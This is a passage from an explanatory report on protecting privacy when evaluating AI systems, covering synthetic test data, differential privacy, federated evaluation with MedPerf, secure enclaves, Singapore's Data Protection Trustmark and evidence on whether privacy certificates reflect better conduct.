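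Studies of images show more clearly how scores change when synthetic data replace real data. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) tested a disease classifier on 16,761 real images and the same number of synthetic ones. Accuracy differed by 0.9 percentage points, but precision (the share of positive diagnoses that were correct) and two related measures differed by 1.8 to 3.5 points. The reliability of the synthetic results for a subgroup depended on the subgroup's size.

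*Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026) tested four AI models on detecting road debris in real and synthetic drone photographs. All four scored lower on the synthetic images but ranked in the same order, and the best model stayed first in each of 10,000 statistical resamplings. The models also raised more false alarms on the synthetic images, and their errors followed a different pattern. This suggests that synthetic data can be good enough for choosing between products but a poor basis for estimating how often one fails.

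*Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (2025) is more favourable, making a theoretical case that synthetic examples can help measure a model's error. But they can't add much information about people missing from the original records. A hospital that generates 100,000 synthetic patients from 2,000 real ones still has evidence from only 2,000 people. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* describes research in which standard statistical methods gave biased results and badly miscalibrated confidence intervals when applied to synthetic data as if it were real.

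*Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series* (2025) describes a way to check whether synthetic patients are worth using for a particular group. The researchers treat a model's performance on a large set of real patients from the group as the truth, then test whether a small real sample or a large synthetic one gives a closer estimate. The check needs many real patients, so a hospital can't run it on the rare groups it would most like to check.

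### Differential privacy

With either method, the hospital has to guess what an attacker might know. Differential privacy avoids this by limiting how much any one record can affect what the hospital publishes. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in a 2006 paper, according to PDPC's guide.

Suppose D and D′ are two sets of records that differ in one record, and M is a procedure that uses randomness to turn a set of records into a published result. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

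Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) is the privacy loss, and a smaller value means stronger protection. Delta (δ) allows for a small probability that the limit fails, and it is zero in this example. With ε = 1, changing one patient's record can make any result at most e, or about 2.7, times as likely. If a coin toss had decided whether to include that patient, someone who saw the result could guess the toss correctly at most 73 percent of the time, whatever else they knew about the patient.

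Now suppose a grader has marked each of n chatbot conversations as a pass or a failure, and the hospital wants to publish the failure rate. Changing one conversation changes the number of failures by at most one, so it changes the rate by at most 1/n. The hospital can get the required protection by adding a random number from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. Its scale, which is also the average size of the noise, has to be the largest possible change divided by ε:

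scale = 1/(nε)

This works because moving a Laplace curve sideways by 1/n changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε.

For 2,000 conversations and ε = 1, the scale is 1/2,000, or 0.05 percentage points. The noise stays within about three times the scale 95 percent of the time, so a true failure rate of 6 percent would nearly always come out between 5.85 and 6.15 percent. For a subgroup of 50 conversations, the scale is 1/50, or 2 percentage points, and the same true rate could come out between 0 and 12 percent. In both cases the noise is equivalent to about one conversation, which is a much larger share of 50 than of 2,000.

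A sample of 50 gives a rough estimate even without added noise. If the true rate is 6 percent, the standard error from sampling alone is about 3.4 percentage points. The noise added for privacy has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so it makes a single published figure somewhat less precise.

The calculated noise protects one conversation. A patient who had ten conversations could change the rate by 10/n, so protecting the whole patient takes ten times as much noise, which is 0.5 points for the full set and 20 points for the subgroup.

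### How the loss adds up

Safety reports usually contain more than one result, and the privacy losses add up. If a hospital publishes two results from the same conversations, each with its own noise, one record can change the probability of each result by a factor of up to e^ε, and the probability of the pair by up to e^(2ε). Twenty results with ε = 1 each have a total ε of 20, which allows a factor of about 485 million and gives almost no guarantee of privacy.

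To keep the total at 1, the hospital has to divide it among the results, so each one needs more noise. The table gives the scale of the noise in percentage points.

| Results sharing a total ε of 1 | 2,000 conversations | 200 conversations | 50 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 2 | 8 |
| 20 | 1 | 10 | 40 |

Twenty results about the full set are still usable, but twenty about the group of 50 are too noisy to use. More refined accounting, which accepts a small δ, makes the total privacy loss grow more slowly when there are many results. Privacy losses from results about separate groups don't add up. If the hospital divides its 2,000 conversations into 40 fixed groups of 50, each conversation affects only one group's rate, so publishing all 40 rates causes no more privacy loss than publishing one. A second breakdown of the same conversations, say by language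 after one by age, adds to the total.

Organisations often accept an ε much larger than 1. PDPC lists values of 2 to 8 for several kinds of data that Apple collects, and 17.14 for the file on individuals in the 2020 US census. The census value allows one person's record to change the probability of a result by a factor of about 28 million. The actual leak may be far smaller than the formula permits, and PDPC describes a way to test this for synthetic data. An auditor picks the most unusual records, leaves each out of the generator's training data with a probability of 50 percent, and then tries to tell from the output which ones were included. The further the auditor's accuracy rises above 50 percent, the larger the actual ε must be.

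Developers can also train a synthetic data generator with differential privacy, by adding noise during training. The formal privacy guarantee then covers everything the generator produces, however many results people later calculate from it. PDPC cautions that the noise may make the data less accurate. The loss of accuracy would probably be greatest for the smallest groups in the data.

### Measuring harm in small groups

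A chatbot that fails 2 percent of patients overall might fail 12 percent of those who write in a minority language. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) notes that machine learning studies repeatedly find high error rates concentrated in specific subgroups. It recommends choosing the groups before looking at the data and reporting the worst group's result alongside the average.

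Differential privacy makes it hard to identify the group for which the chatbot performs worst. Suppose the chatbot performs equally well for all 40 groups of 50 patients. With ε = 1, the added noise alone would typically make one group look about 7 points worse than it is. Readers might see a harm that doesn't exist, and they could easily miss a real difference of 10 points among the false ones.

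Using more conversations would reduce the privacy noise, which shrinks in proportion to their number. Sampling error shrinks more slowly, with the square root of that number. With 500 conversations from the minority-language group, the noise at ε = 1 would have a scale of 0.2 points. A single hospital may not have that many, but several could combine their results without moving the records.

Merging small groups into a larger one also reduces the noise, but it can hide a high failure rate in one of them. If 50 patients with a failure rate of 12 percent are grouped with 450 whose rate is 2 percent, the combined rate is 3 percent, only a quarter of the smaller group's rate.

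The hospital can avoid adding most of the noise by using a trusted grader, who signs a confidentiality agreement, reads all 50 conversations and gives the hospital the exact number of failures with a description of each. The hospital already holds the records, so it learns nothing new about its patients from the exact figures. Only the results that go to the developer or the public need noise, and the hospital can release fewer of them, perhaps just the overall failure rate and the rate for the group that most worried the grader.

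Differential privacy doesn't protect patients from the grader, who sees everything they wrote. Outsiders can't check the exact figures, so they have to trust the grader. The hospital could ask a second person to grade the same conversations, which would make the result more credible but also give another stranger access to them.

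## Federated evaluation and sending the model to the data

A hospital can avoid showing patients' messages to outside graders by running the test itself. In federated evaluation, the developer sends its model to the hospital, which runs it on its own records and shares only the scores. Several hospitals can run the same test and combine their results to cover more patients, and more kinds of patient, than any one of them could.

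The main example is MedPerf, MLCommons' open platform for testing medical AI. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2021), in *MedPerf*, set out the original design.

### How a test runs at several hospitals

Suppose a developer has software that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans. A benchmark committee first decides which patients the test covers, how doctors should mark the tumours and how to calculate the score. According to MLCommons, the committee oversees the whole process, including who can see the results. It also provides a trial version with an example model and public scans, so hospitals can find faults in their setup before they use real records.

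Each hospital then receives three containers, which are packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run. According to ZDNET's *MedPerf aims to speed medical AI while keeping data private*, the first prepares the hospital's records for the test, the second contains the trained model and only makes predictions from the prepared records, and the third compares the predictions with the doctors' markings and calculates the scores.

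An administrator at the hospital has to approve every run and every upload of results, and the software keeps a log for auditors. In the 2021 design, new code has no network access and can read only some of the hospital's files, so a malicious model can't simply send the scans to its developer. A central server lists the models and datasets but stores only a hash of each.

A chatbot test could follow the same steps. The hospital's own doctors could grade the answers, or the committee could supply a grading model in a container. In either case, no outsider would need to read the patients' messages.

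### How it differs from federated learning

Federated learning also sends a model to the data, but for training. A coordinator sends the current version to each site, the sites train it on their own records and return the changes, and the coordinator merges these into a new version. This usually takes many rounds. Intel describes a project with Penn Medicine that used data from 71 institutions on six continents and improved brain tumour detection by 33 percent.

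Federated evaluation doesn't change the model, and far less information leaves each site than in federated training. In training, each site sends out changes to the model, which can run to millions of numbers, and Karargyris and colleagues warn that patient data may leak through them. An accuracy figure for 1,000 scans has only 1,001 possible values, or about 10 bits of information. Karargyris and colleagues therefore expect hospitals to accept federated evaluation more readily, and hope that it will get them used to the technology that training requires.

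*Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) compares several platforms and classes MedPerf as a tool for evaluation only. MedPerf's core design supports only evaluation, but MLCommons has since connected it to OpenFL, Intel's training software, for a study that needed both training and evaluation.

### What MedPerf has tested

*Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) introduced MedPerf to a wider audience. ZDNET reports that the first sample tests were in radiology and surgery. They ran both on local machines and in the cloud and, according to Dana-Farber's *Bridging the Gap Between Medical AI Research and Real World Clinical Impact*, included outlining brain tumours and the pancreas. In a larger project, the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) Challenge, researchers used MedPerf to compare 41 models across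 32 sites on six continents.

A follow-up study, FeTS 2.0, examines patients treated for glioblastoma, a rare brain tumour. A single hospital sees few such patients, so a sizeable test needs many hospitals. By August 2024, 51 institutions had joined the study.

MLCommons says that researchers can test several models at the same sites in hours instead of months. That probably applies only after the sites have prepared their records. Alexandros Karargyris, who co-chairs the group behind MedPerf, calls data preparation "a major bottleneck" and says that spreading the data over many sites makes it worse.

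### What an average hides

Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* that one model in the FeTS validation work reached 95 percent accuracy at one institution and only 63 percent at another. The article doesn't give the number of scans at either site. A combined result can easily conceal such a gap, as an invented example with the same two scores shows.

| Hospital | Scans | Correct | Accuracy |
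|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |
| B | 600 | 564 | 94% |
| C | 300 | 279 | 93% |
| D | 100 | 63 | 63% |
| All four | 2,000 | 1,856 | 92.8% |

Leaving out hospital D would raise the combined accuracy only from 92.8 to 94.4 percent. A buyer who saw only the 92.8 percent figure would have no reason to worry, even though the software errs more than six times as often at D as at the other three hospitals. Giving each hospital equal weight gives an average of 86 percent, which looks suspicious but doesn't show which hospital has the problem.

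The obvious remedy is to report each hospital's score. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, recommends this for federated learning in *Data Readiness*. The 2021 MedPerf design instead combined the sites' scores before releasing them, to protect privacy.

Separate scores are less useful when sites are very small. Suppose 40 hospitals test 10 scans each, and the software's true accuracy is 93 percent at every hospital. There is still about a two-in-three chance that the software will get 7 or fewer scans right at one or more of them. A committee that sees a low score from such a site should ask for more scans before it blames the software. At hospital D, which tested 100 scans, the shortfall is much too large to be due to chance.

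### When hospitals label their data differently

A real difference between two hospitals' scores may reflect how their doctors outline tumours rather than how well the software performs. Researchers often score an outline with the Dice measure, which is twice the volume that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their volumes. Suppose the software marks 30 millilitres of tumour and a doctor at one hospital marks the same region. The score is 2 × 30 / (30 + 30), or 100 percent. If a doctor at another hospital, looking at an identical scan, also includes 20 millilitres of swelling around the tumour, the same software outline scores 2 × 30 / (30 + 50), or 75 percent.

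Inconsistencies of this kind are hard to avoid because the scans can't leave the hospital. According to MLCommons, each institution in FeTS 2.0 typically asked its own expert to mark the tumours, and these experts varied in experience. MedPerf's preparation software can bring files into a common format, but *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* describes the harmonisation as only partial because each benchmark has its own preparation rules.

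Finding individual mistakes is harder still. If every model fails the same item in a public benchmark, anyone can inspect that item and may find that the answer key is wrong. In a federated test, the committee sees only a lower score. The registered hash can confirm that the hospital hasn't changed its data since registration, but the data may have been wrong from the start. The hospital's staff can check the markings, but they may have no reason to suspect a problem unless they know how the same model did elsewhere.

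MLCommons is exploring several solutions. A trained model could check the experts' markings or draft them in advance. Drafting saves work, but if doctors accept most of the drafts, the test will favour software that makes the same mistakes as the drafting model. A central pool of experts could instead mark every hospital's scans remotely, which would make the labels more consistent but let outsiders see the images. The committee could also ask each hospital's expert to mark the same few public scans, which would expose differences in their definitions without revealing anything about patients.

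### What a score can reveal about a patient

Test scores contain little information, but sometimes enough to expose a person. If a hospital publishes its software's accuracy on a rare tumour that only one patient has, the figure is either 0 or 100 percent, and readers learn whether the software was right about that patient. GovTech's *Risk Management* recommends withholding or merging results about very small groups. That advice concerns federated analytics, in which organisations calculate statistics on data that stays where it is, but it applies equally to test scores.

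A developer that can submit more than one model could learn something more sensitive, such as a patient's diagnosis. Suppose it knows that a hospital's test set includes exactly one 86-year-old man, and that the files give each patient's age and sex. It submits a model that outputs "no tumour" for everyone, then a copy that outputs "tumour" for 86-year-old men only. If the copy gets one more case right, the man has a tumour.

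A minimum group size wouldn't prevent this, because both scores cover every patient in the test. GovTech recommends limiting the permitted queries and watching for suspicious sequences. An administrator who inspects the two models might notice the trick in a few lines of ordinary code, but probably not in a neural network with millions of weights. Differential privacy would be a more dependable defence, but the noise it adds would distort scores most at small sites.

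The hospitals could also use secure multi-party computation to add up their results, so that the coordinator learns only the total. But then nobody outside hospital D would learn that the software fails there. As a compromise, the committee could see each hospital's score in confidence and publish separate scores only for the larger hospitals.

### Protecting the model from the hospital

The hospital's administrators control the machine that runs the model, and putting the model in a container doesn't stop them from copying it. This doesn't matter if the developer has already published the model. If the model is proprietary, federated evaluation effectively means giving the hospital the weights, which developers almost always refuse to do.

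The 2023 MedPerf paper, as quoted by ZDNET, anticipated models that developers offer only through an interface. For these models, the container would hold a small program that passes requests to the private model. This would protect the weights but send patients' data to the developer's servers, which federated evaluation is supposed to prevent. The program would also need a network connection, which new code does not get under the 2021 design.

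The version of MedPerf that Google Cloud and MLCommons launched in August 2026 addresses this by running encrypted imaging models inside a secure enclave. Mitchell reports that neither the hospitals nor Google can see the patient data or the model's code during the test, so a hospital can't copy the model. Google used the same type of hardware for the Gemini pilot. Researchers in the FeTS project already use the system with private brain scans from several countries.

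The enclave is in Google's cloud, so the scans have to travel there in encrypted form, which is not quite sending the model to the data. A hospital whose rules forbid records to leave its premises may not be able to take part, however good the encryption is. Google is a more neutral host here than it was in the Gemini pilot, provided the model under test comes from another company. Both sides still have to trust Google not to attack its own hardware.

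An earlier MLCommons prototype, built with Intel and Notre Dame, let a hospital place its dataset in an enclave, either on its own premises or in the cloud, with rules for its use. The software checked each request against those rules, so staff didn't have to run each test themselves. An enclave on the hospital's premises keeps the scans on site but exposes the developer's model to physical attacks.

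### What carries over from Singapore's guide

PDPC published its *Guide on Federated Learning* on 20 July 2026, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners. Rajah & Tann Asia's *PDPC Launches Guide on Federated Learning* outlines the three stages the guide takes an organisation through: assessing whether the method suits the problem, assessing whether the participants are ready, and designing the system. The guide also has a shorter part on federated analytics. GovTech's companion *Federated Learning Deployment Guide* covers the practical work.

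The guidance is mainly for organisations that train a model together, but much of it also applies to testing. The table lists steps from GovTech's *Governance, Approval, and Cost Considerations* and what a federated test would need for each.

| Step in federated learning | In a federated test |
|---|---|
| Approve the use case and consider alternatives | Carries over; a public or synthetic test set may be good enough |
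| Review what data leaves each participant | Carries over, but for scores and logs instead of changes to the model |
| Review security and plan for incidents | Carries over, and should also cover theft of the model |
| Agree who may join, the minimum data quality and who sees the results | Carries over |
| Decide who owns the trained model and who may retrain it | Mostly unnecessary, because the developer already owns it; the host still has to delete its copy |
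| Set the number of training rounds | Unnecessary |

GovTech's advice on preparing data applies here almost unchanged. Each participant fills in a manifest that describes its dataset without showing any records. The manifest states the number of records, the period they cover, how much data is missing, how the participant defined the labels and how it preprocessed the data. A committee comparing two hospitals' manifests might discover before the test that only one hospital counts swelling as part of the tumour.

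The analytics part of GovTech's *Governance and Operating Model* is in some ways a closer match for evaluation, which also produces statistics and not a new model. It recommends that participants agree in advance which analyses to allow, that a named person check results before release, and that the system log every request. MedPerf already does much of this by requiring the hospital's approval for each run and upload.

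For a test, the committee should also fix the list of sites before the first run and require a public explanation for any that drop out. Organisations that train a model together generally all want it to work well, but a developer whose product is being tested wants a high score. If the developer could see the results before choosing which hospitals to include, it could leave out hospital D and report 94.4 percent. A hospital that had already bought the software might also prefer to keep a bad result private.

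## Singapore's Data Protection Trustmark and what it certifies

A bank that hires an outside firm to grade its chatbot's answers needs some reason to trust the firm with personal data, because the graders read customers' conversations, which encryption can't hide from them. In Singapore, the firm can offer the Data Protection Trustmark, a certificate that the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency for the digital economy, introduced in a pilot. The certificate is voluntary and covers a whole organisation, as IMDA's *Data Protection Trustmark Certification* explains. Six organisations had received it by early 2019, according to IMDA's *DPTM Media Factsheet*.

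### Who may apply

IMDA's *Data Protection Trustmark Scheme Information Kit* (2021) is the fullest public account of the rules, but it predates the national standard, SS 714:2025, so some details may have changed. An applicant had to be an organisation formed or recognised under Singapore law, or have an office or place of business in Singapore, so a foreign evaluator with no presence there could not apply. Public agencies could not apply either, which would rule out a testing institute that is part of the government.

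Every legal entity needed its own certificate, even if its parent company already had one. An applicant had to declare any investigation by Singapore's privacy regulator, PDPC, and any breach of the data protection law in the previous two years, but these did not disqualify it. A company could reapply three months after a failed application or six months after losing its certificate.

In 2021 most large companies paid S$535 to apply, plus an assessment fee that depended on their size and the assessor they chose. IMDA estimated that the assessment would take three to five and a half months, including up to two months to correct any failings. Companies can still seek government grants to help pay for certification and for consultants who prepare them for it.

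### What the auditors look for

The Singapore Standards eShop's *SS 714:2025 Data protection trustmark* (2025) summarises the standard's four principles, which closely match those of the earlier scheme. The middle column of the table combines this summary with examples from the 2021 kit, and the last column applies the principles to a hypothetical AI testing firm.

| Principle | What the organisation needs | What this could mean at a testing firm |
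|---|---|---|
| Governance and transparency | Written policies, risk assessments, staff training, a plan for data breaches, and a data protection officer whom the public can contact | The firm assessed the risks before its graders opened any customer's conversations |
| Management of personal data | A clear purpose for using the data, notice to the people concerned, and their consent | The firm doesn't train its own grading model on conversations that it received for a test |
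| Care of personal data | Reasonable security, tests of that security, accurate records, and rules for keeping and disposing of data | Only the assigned graders can open the files, and a log shows when the firm deleted them |
| Individuals' rights | Procedures for people to withdraw consent, see their data and correct it | The firm can find one customer's conversations if the bank passes on a request |

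*SS 714:2025 and the Future of Singapore's Data Protection Trustmark* (Lim, 2025) describes a two-stage audit. Auditors first read the company's documents and interview its data protection officer, chief executive and other senior managers. They then visit the premises, examine physical and computer security, interview the staff who handle the data and look through records. Lim works for Straits Interactive, which sells help with certification, and much of her account comes from a manager at Guardian, one of the companies that carry out the audits.

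The second stage is meant to identify policies that a company has written but does not follow. Lim writes that a company whose policy requires yearly supplier reviews should have records of those reviews for the past three years. A testing firm would likewise need both a policy telling staff to delete old conversations and evidence that the conversations had been deleted.

Much of this depends on what a company has promised to do, and modest promises are easier to keep. The 2021 criteria required "reasonable" security and left a lot to the auditor's judgement. They also required the company to test its own security measures, but the published procedure doesn't have the auditors try to break in.

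### What changed in July 2025

According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *New initiatives announced to help businesses protect data and deploy AI*, IMDA worked with the Singapore Accreditation Council and Enterprise Singapore, a government agency that supports businesses, to turn the scheme into a national standard. The change was announced alongside initiatives on AI testing and privacy technology. The table draws mainly on the article's comparison of the two versions.

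| | Before July 2025 | Since July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes the application | IMDA | The certification body |
| Who carries out the audit | An assessment body | The same certification body |
| Who awards the certificate | IMDA, after reading the assessor's report | The certification body |
| Who vouches for the auditors | IMDA, which appointed them | The Singapore Accreditation Council |
| How often auditors visit | Once, at the start of each three-year term | At the start, then every year |
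| How the requirements read | Less precisely | "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation |

A certification body is a company that audits organisations and issues certificates. The applicant chooses one and pays it. IMDA lists seven, including BSI and TÜV SÜD, up from five in 2021.

Accreditation is a check on the auditors. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 4/2018* (2018), which cover European data protection certificates, describe its purpose as an authoritative statement that a certification body is competent. In Singapore, the accreditation council assesses each body against ISO/IEC 17021-1, an international standard for companies that audit management systems, and against the council's own criteria for the trustmark. A body must first obtain IMDA's support, according to the Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of Data Protection Trustmark Accreditation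 Programme* (2025). IMDA therefore still has a say in who audits, and its website continues to describe the seven bodies as its appointees.

The certificate still lasts three years. Under the old scheme, a company that stopped following its procedures a month after the audit could go nearly three years before an auditor returned. Now a surveillance audit should take place within about a year. These audits are usually smaller than the first, so they may not always cover the department that handles AI tests.

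MLex's *Singapore elevates data protection trustmark into national standard* (2025) reports that the new standard sets out clearer requirements on third parties and overseas transfers. The 2021 criteria already covered both. Companies had to ensure that third parties protected personal data, and the checklist applied the rules on keeping and disposing of data to third parties too. Companies also needed policies for overseas transfers, including transfers by a supplier, that complied with the law.

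Both topics matter in AI testing because a testing firm rarely does everything on its own computers. It may send customers' conversations to a language model in another country for grading, or hire freelancers abroad to read them. Clearer requirements make it easier for an auditor to ask which suppliers receive the conversations and what the contracts say, but they don't in themselves make the transfer legal. IMDA's *Global and APEC CBPR Information Kit* (2025) describes the separate certificates IMDA runs for transfers across borders.

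Under the 2021 rules, a certified company had to tell IMDA promptly, even between audits, about a change of control or a new product or service that might affect its compliance. A consultancy that started grading chatbot conversations halfway through its certification term would probably have had to report the new service. A company could say that it held the trustmark, but it couldn't use the mark to suggest that a particular product or service, such as AI testing, had passed the audit.

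### Who holds the mark

IMDA's *List of Data Protection Trustmark Certified Organisations* (2026) has 409 entries as of 31 July 2026, by a hand count. The number of independent organisations is smaller because each legal entity has its own entry. The surgical group HC Surgical Specialists has 15 entries, the accounting firm BDO has seven, and EY and the transport company Grab have six each. Counting each of these groups once would reduce the total to 379.

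Trustmark holders include large banks such as DBS, OCBC and UOB, the main telephone companies, several hospitals, Nanyang Technological University and the Singapore Red Cross. They also include many small recruitment agencies, accountants and software companies, as well as a church, a paint manufacturer and a laundry. Most handle personal data about customers, patients or staff, but few are known for testing AI.

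The directory doesn't describe what its members do, so readers can't tell from it how many of them test AI. It includes softScheck, a security testing company; PwC's Singapore risk services business; and Singapore businesses connected with Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud and Huawei Cloud. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft aren't listed under their own names.

About 220 of the 409 certificates in the directory end before July 2028. Certificates last three years, so those companies must have received their current ones before the national standard took effect. The directory doesn't show which version of the requirements each company met, or whether the older holders now have annual audits. Three certificates had end dates in May 2026, two months before the directory came out, perhaps because renewals were still in progress.

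### What a certificate tells a bank

Suppose a bank in Singapore wants to know whether its customer service chatbot gives harmful financial advice. It hires a testing firm, which holds the trustmark, to read 2,000 real conversations and try some secret questions on the underlying model.

The bank should first check that the certificate belongs to the company that will sign the contract. The six EY certificates, for example, cover six named entities for three years from April 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *EY Singapore wins data protection & cyber trust marks*). They would not cover a seventh entity that received the conversations. The bank's own certificate, if it has one, doesn't cover the testing firm either.

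| The bank's question | Does the certificate help? | What else the bank needs |
|---|---|---|
| Is someone at the firm responsible for personal data? | Yes | The person's name and contact details |
| Does the firm have a plan for a leak? | Yes | A deadline in the contract for telling the bank |
| Can only the right staff read the conversations? | Partly; auditors look at the firm's general controls | A list of graders and a log of access |
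| Will the firm's suppliers protect the conversations? | Partly | The names of the suppliers and what each receives |
| Will the firm delete the conversations? | Partly; it should have a procedure | A date in the contract and confirmation afterwards |
| Are the model weights safe from theft? | No | An enclave, or a test through the developer's interface |
| Will the secret questions stay out of training data? | No | An enclave, or a contract with the developer |
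| Is the firm competent to test AI? | No | Its past work, and a second grader for a sample |
| Is the privacy technology set up correctly? | No | A technical review, such as a check of the attestation report |
| Is the chatbot safe? | No | The test itself |

Some of the answers are negative because model weights and benchmark questions usually aren't personal data. If the firm keeps the weights and questions on the same servers as the conversations, the same passwords and access rules may protect all three. But an auditor could reasonably pass a firm that keeps its benchmark in an unprotected folder.

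An auditor may confirm that a company uses a privacy technology but not check whether it works. Suppose the testing firm publishes failure rates with differential privacy, but adds only enough noise to hide one conversation per customer when some customers had ten. The firm's policy of anonymising results and its record that staff ran the software would both look fine. An auditor would have to understand the noise calculation to find the error.

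Still, the certificate saves the bank from sending its own staff to ask about training, breach plans and disposal, so it can concentrate on the people who will read its conversations and the suppliers who will receive them. It may also spare a small testing firm with twenty clients from answering the same questions twenty times.

### How web privacy seals performed

Certified companies may not treat data better than uncertified ones. The best-known study of this question concerns an older kind of certificate, the privacy seals that websites displayed in the 2000s. The largest issuer, an American organisation called TRUSTe, charged websites for its seal.

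The economist Benjamin Edelman compared sites that had a TRUSTe seal with other popular sites in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011). For an independent measure of conduct, he used SiteAdvisor, a service that automatically visited websites, downloaded programs to check them for spyware, and signed up at each site with a new email address to see how much junk mail followed.

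SiteAdvisor's tests marked 5.4 percent of the TRUSTe-certified sites as untrustworthy, more than twice the 2.5 percent rate among the other sites. The difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites. Edelman ran this second comparison because sites that sell things or collect email addresses may have more opportunities to misbehave and more reason to buy a seal, which could have explained the difference.

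The study has limits as a guide to data protection audits. Spyware and junk mail are only part of how a company treats personal data, and the tests couldn't detect a company that quietly sold its customer records. Edelman also compared sites in a single period rather than before and after certification, so he found that TRUSTe's seal was associated with worse behavior, but not that getting the seal caused it.

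In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against TRUSTe, which had told the public that it rechecked every certified company each year. The commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. It also alleged that TRUSTe had let websites keep describing it as a nonprofit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the case.

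Customers who relied on TRUSTe's seal could not tell companies that had passed their yearly check from those TRUSTe had never rechecked, although the commission did not claim that the unchecked companies were mishandling data. Any certificate that promises annual audits could leave customers with the same uncertainty unless someone confirms that the audits take place.

### Why careless companies may want a seal most

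Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which an offer attracts mainly the people the other side least wants to deal with. A well-known bank gains little from a privacy seal because customers already trust it, while an unknown website with a bad reputation may gain a lot. If the issuer hardly checks, the seal costs both about the same, so the worse company has more reason to buy it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of 1,000 companies are careless with data. Careless companies are keener to be certified, so 30 of them apply, compared with 90 of the 900 careful ones. If every careful applicant passes, careless companies could make up anywhere from none to a quarter of those certified, depending on how many the audit rejects.

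| Careless applicants whom the audit rejects | Careless companies with a certificate | Careful companies with a certificate | Careless share of certified companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 30 | 90 | 25% |
| 20 of 30 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 27 of 30 | 3 | 90 | 3% |

If the audit rejects nobody, a quarter of the certified companies are careless, compared with a tenth of all companies. The audit has to reject two-thirds of the careless applicants for the certified group to match the average, and more than two-thirds for the certificate to indicate better-than-average care.

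Singapore's scheme requires more of applicants than a seal sold with little checking. Auditors visit the premises and ask for records, which a careless company would have to create or forge. Because audits are annual, it would have to keep doing so for three years. This should discourage some of the worst applicants and give auditors more chances to catch those who still apply.

Accreditation deals with a conflict of interest among auditors. Companies pay the certification bodies that audit them, and a company that expects a strict audit from one body can choose one of the other six. Without outside supervision, the bodies might compete by being lenient. The risk of losing accreditation gives them a reason to be strict, provided the accreditation council looks closely enough to notice leniency.

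The 2025 reform also removed a safeguard. Under the old procedure, set out in IMDA's *Process Flow for DPTM Certification*, the assessor sent its report to IMDA, which decided whether to grant the certificate. IMDA did not receive the assessor's fee, so it had little financial reason to approve a weak applicant. Now the company that receives the fee also makes the decision. Whether the new arrangement is stricter overall depends on how thorough the annual audits are and how well the council supervises them. The share of applicants who fail would be useful evidence, but the directory lists only those who passed.

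### The record in Singapore

Some holders had data protection problems before they obtained the mark. In 2020 PDPC fined the Grab subsidiary GrabCar S$10,000 after an app update exposed the personal data of more than 21,000 people. GrabCar received its first certificate in April 2022. The directory doesn't show whether GrabCar sought the certificate to repair its reputation, which would be adverse selection, or learned from its mistake and then asked an outsider to check its work.

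Certification doesn't prevent every later incident either. DBS has held the mark since January 2019. In April 2025 it disclosed that a ransomware attack on Toppan Next Tech, which printed letters for it, might have exposed the statements of about 8,200 customers. The attack did not reach the bank's own systems, and a supplier can be breached even when the bank is careful. But the risk resembles the one the bank takes when it sends conversations to a testing firm, which is why clearer rules on third parties were worth having.

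Two cases among 409 entries are almost no evidence of how often certified companies fail. Companies with millions of customers have more data to lose and are more likely to appear in the news. A fair comparison would match each certified company with an uncertified one of similar size in the same industry and count the incidents at both.

Even then, counting PDPC's published decisions could be misleading. Lim writes that a certified company that suffers a breach may ask PDPC to accept an undertaking, a formal promise to fix the problem, instead of investigating. The trustmark counts in the company's favour. If PDPC accepts undertakings more often from certified companies, they will have fewer formal decisions against them without necessarily having had fewer breaches.

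The evidence for the mark is mostly indirect. Besides the regulator's leniency, Lim mentions that some government agencies give certified bidders extra credit in tenders and that insurers may offer certified organisations better terms for cyber insurance. Insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk, so lower premiums would be fairly good evidence, but she gives no figures for premiums or claims.

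Outside Singapore, Edelman's study found that sites with a privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau, which screened applicants more strictly than TRUSTe, were slightly more trustworthy than other sites. This fits the idea that strict screening can overcome adverse selection, although many other differences between the two programmes could explain the result.

Singapore's 2025 reform makes it possible to test directly whether annual audits improve companies' conduct. Companies certified shortly before July 2025 had one audit for their three-year term, unless they have since moved to the new system, while those certified under the national standard are audited every year. If annual audits work, companies that have them should average fewer breaches by 2028. A researcher would need PDPC's records of all reported breaches, including those that ended in an undertaking, and would have to allow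 for differences between the companies that joined before and after the change.

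## When the law lets test data move between companies and countries

Suppose the bank in Singapore hires a testing firm in Paris to grade its chatbot's answers in 2,000 conversations with customers. Before sending them, the bank replaces each customer's name and account number with a code, and it keeps the list that matches codes to customers. Lawyers call this pseudonymisation. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act (PDPA) governs what the bank may send. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what the firm does with the conversations, even if every customer lives in Singapore.

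### Permission to use the conversations

Under the PDPA, an organisation needs people's consent to use their personal data for a given purpose, unless an exception applies. Customers who let the bank read their messages so it could answer them have not clearly agreed to a test by an outside firm. According to PDPC, companies must obtain additional consent for a new purpose (White, 2026, *Singapore launches AI training data guidelines, expands PETs resources*).

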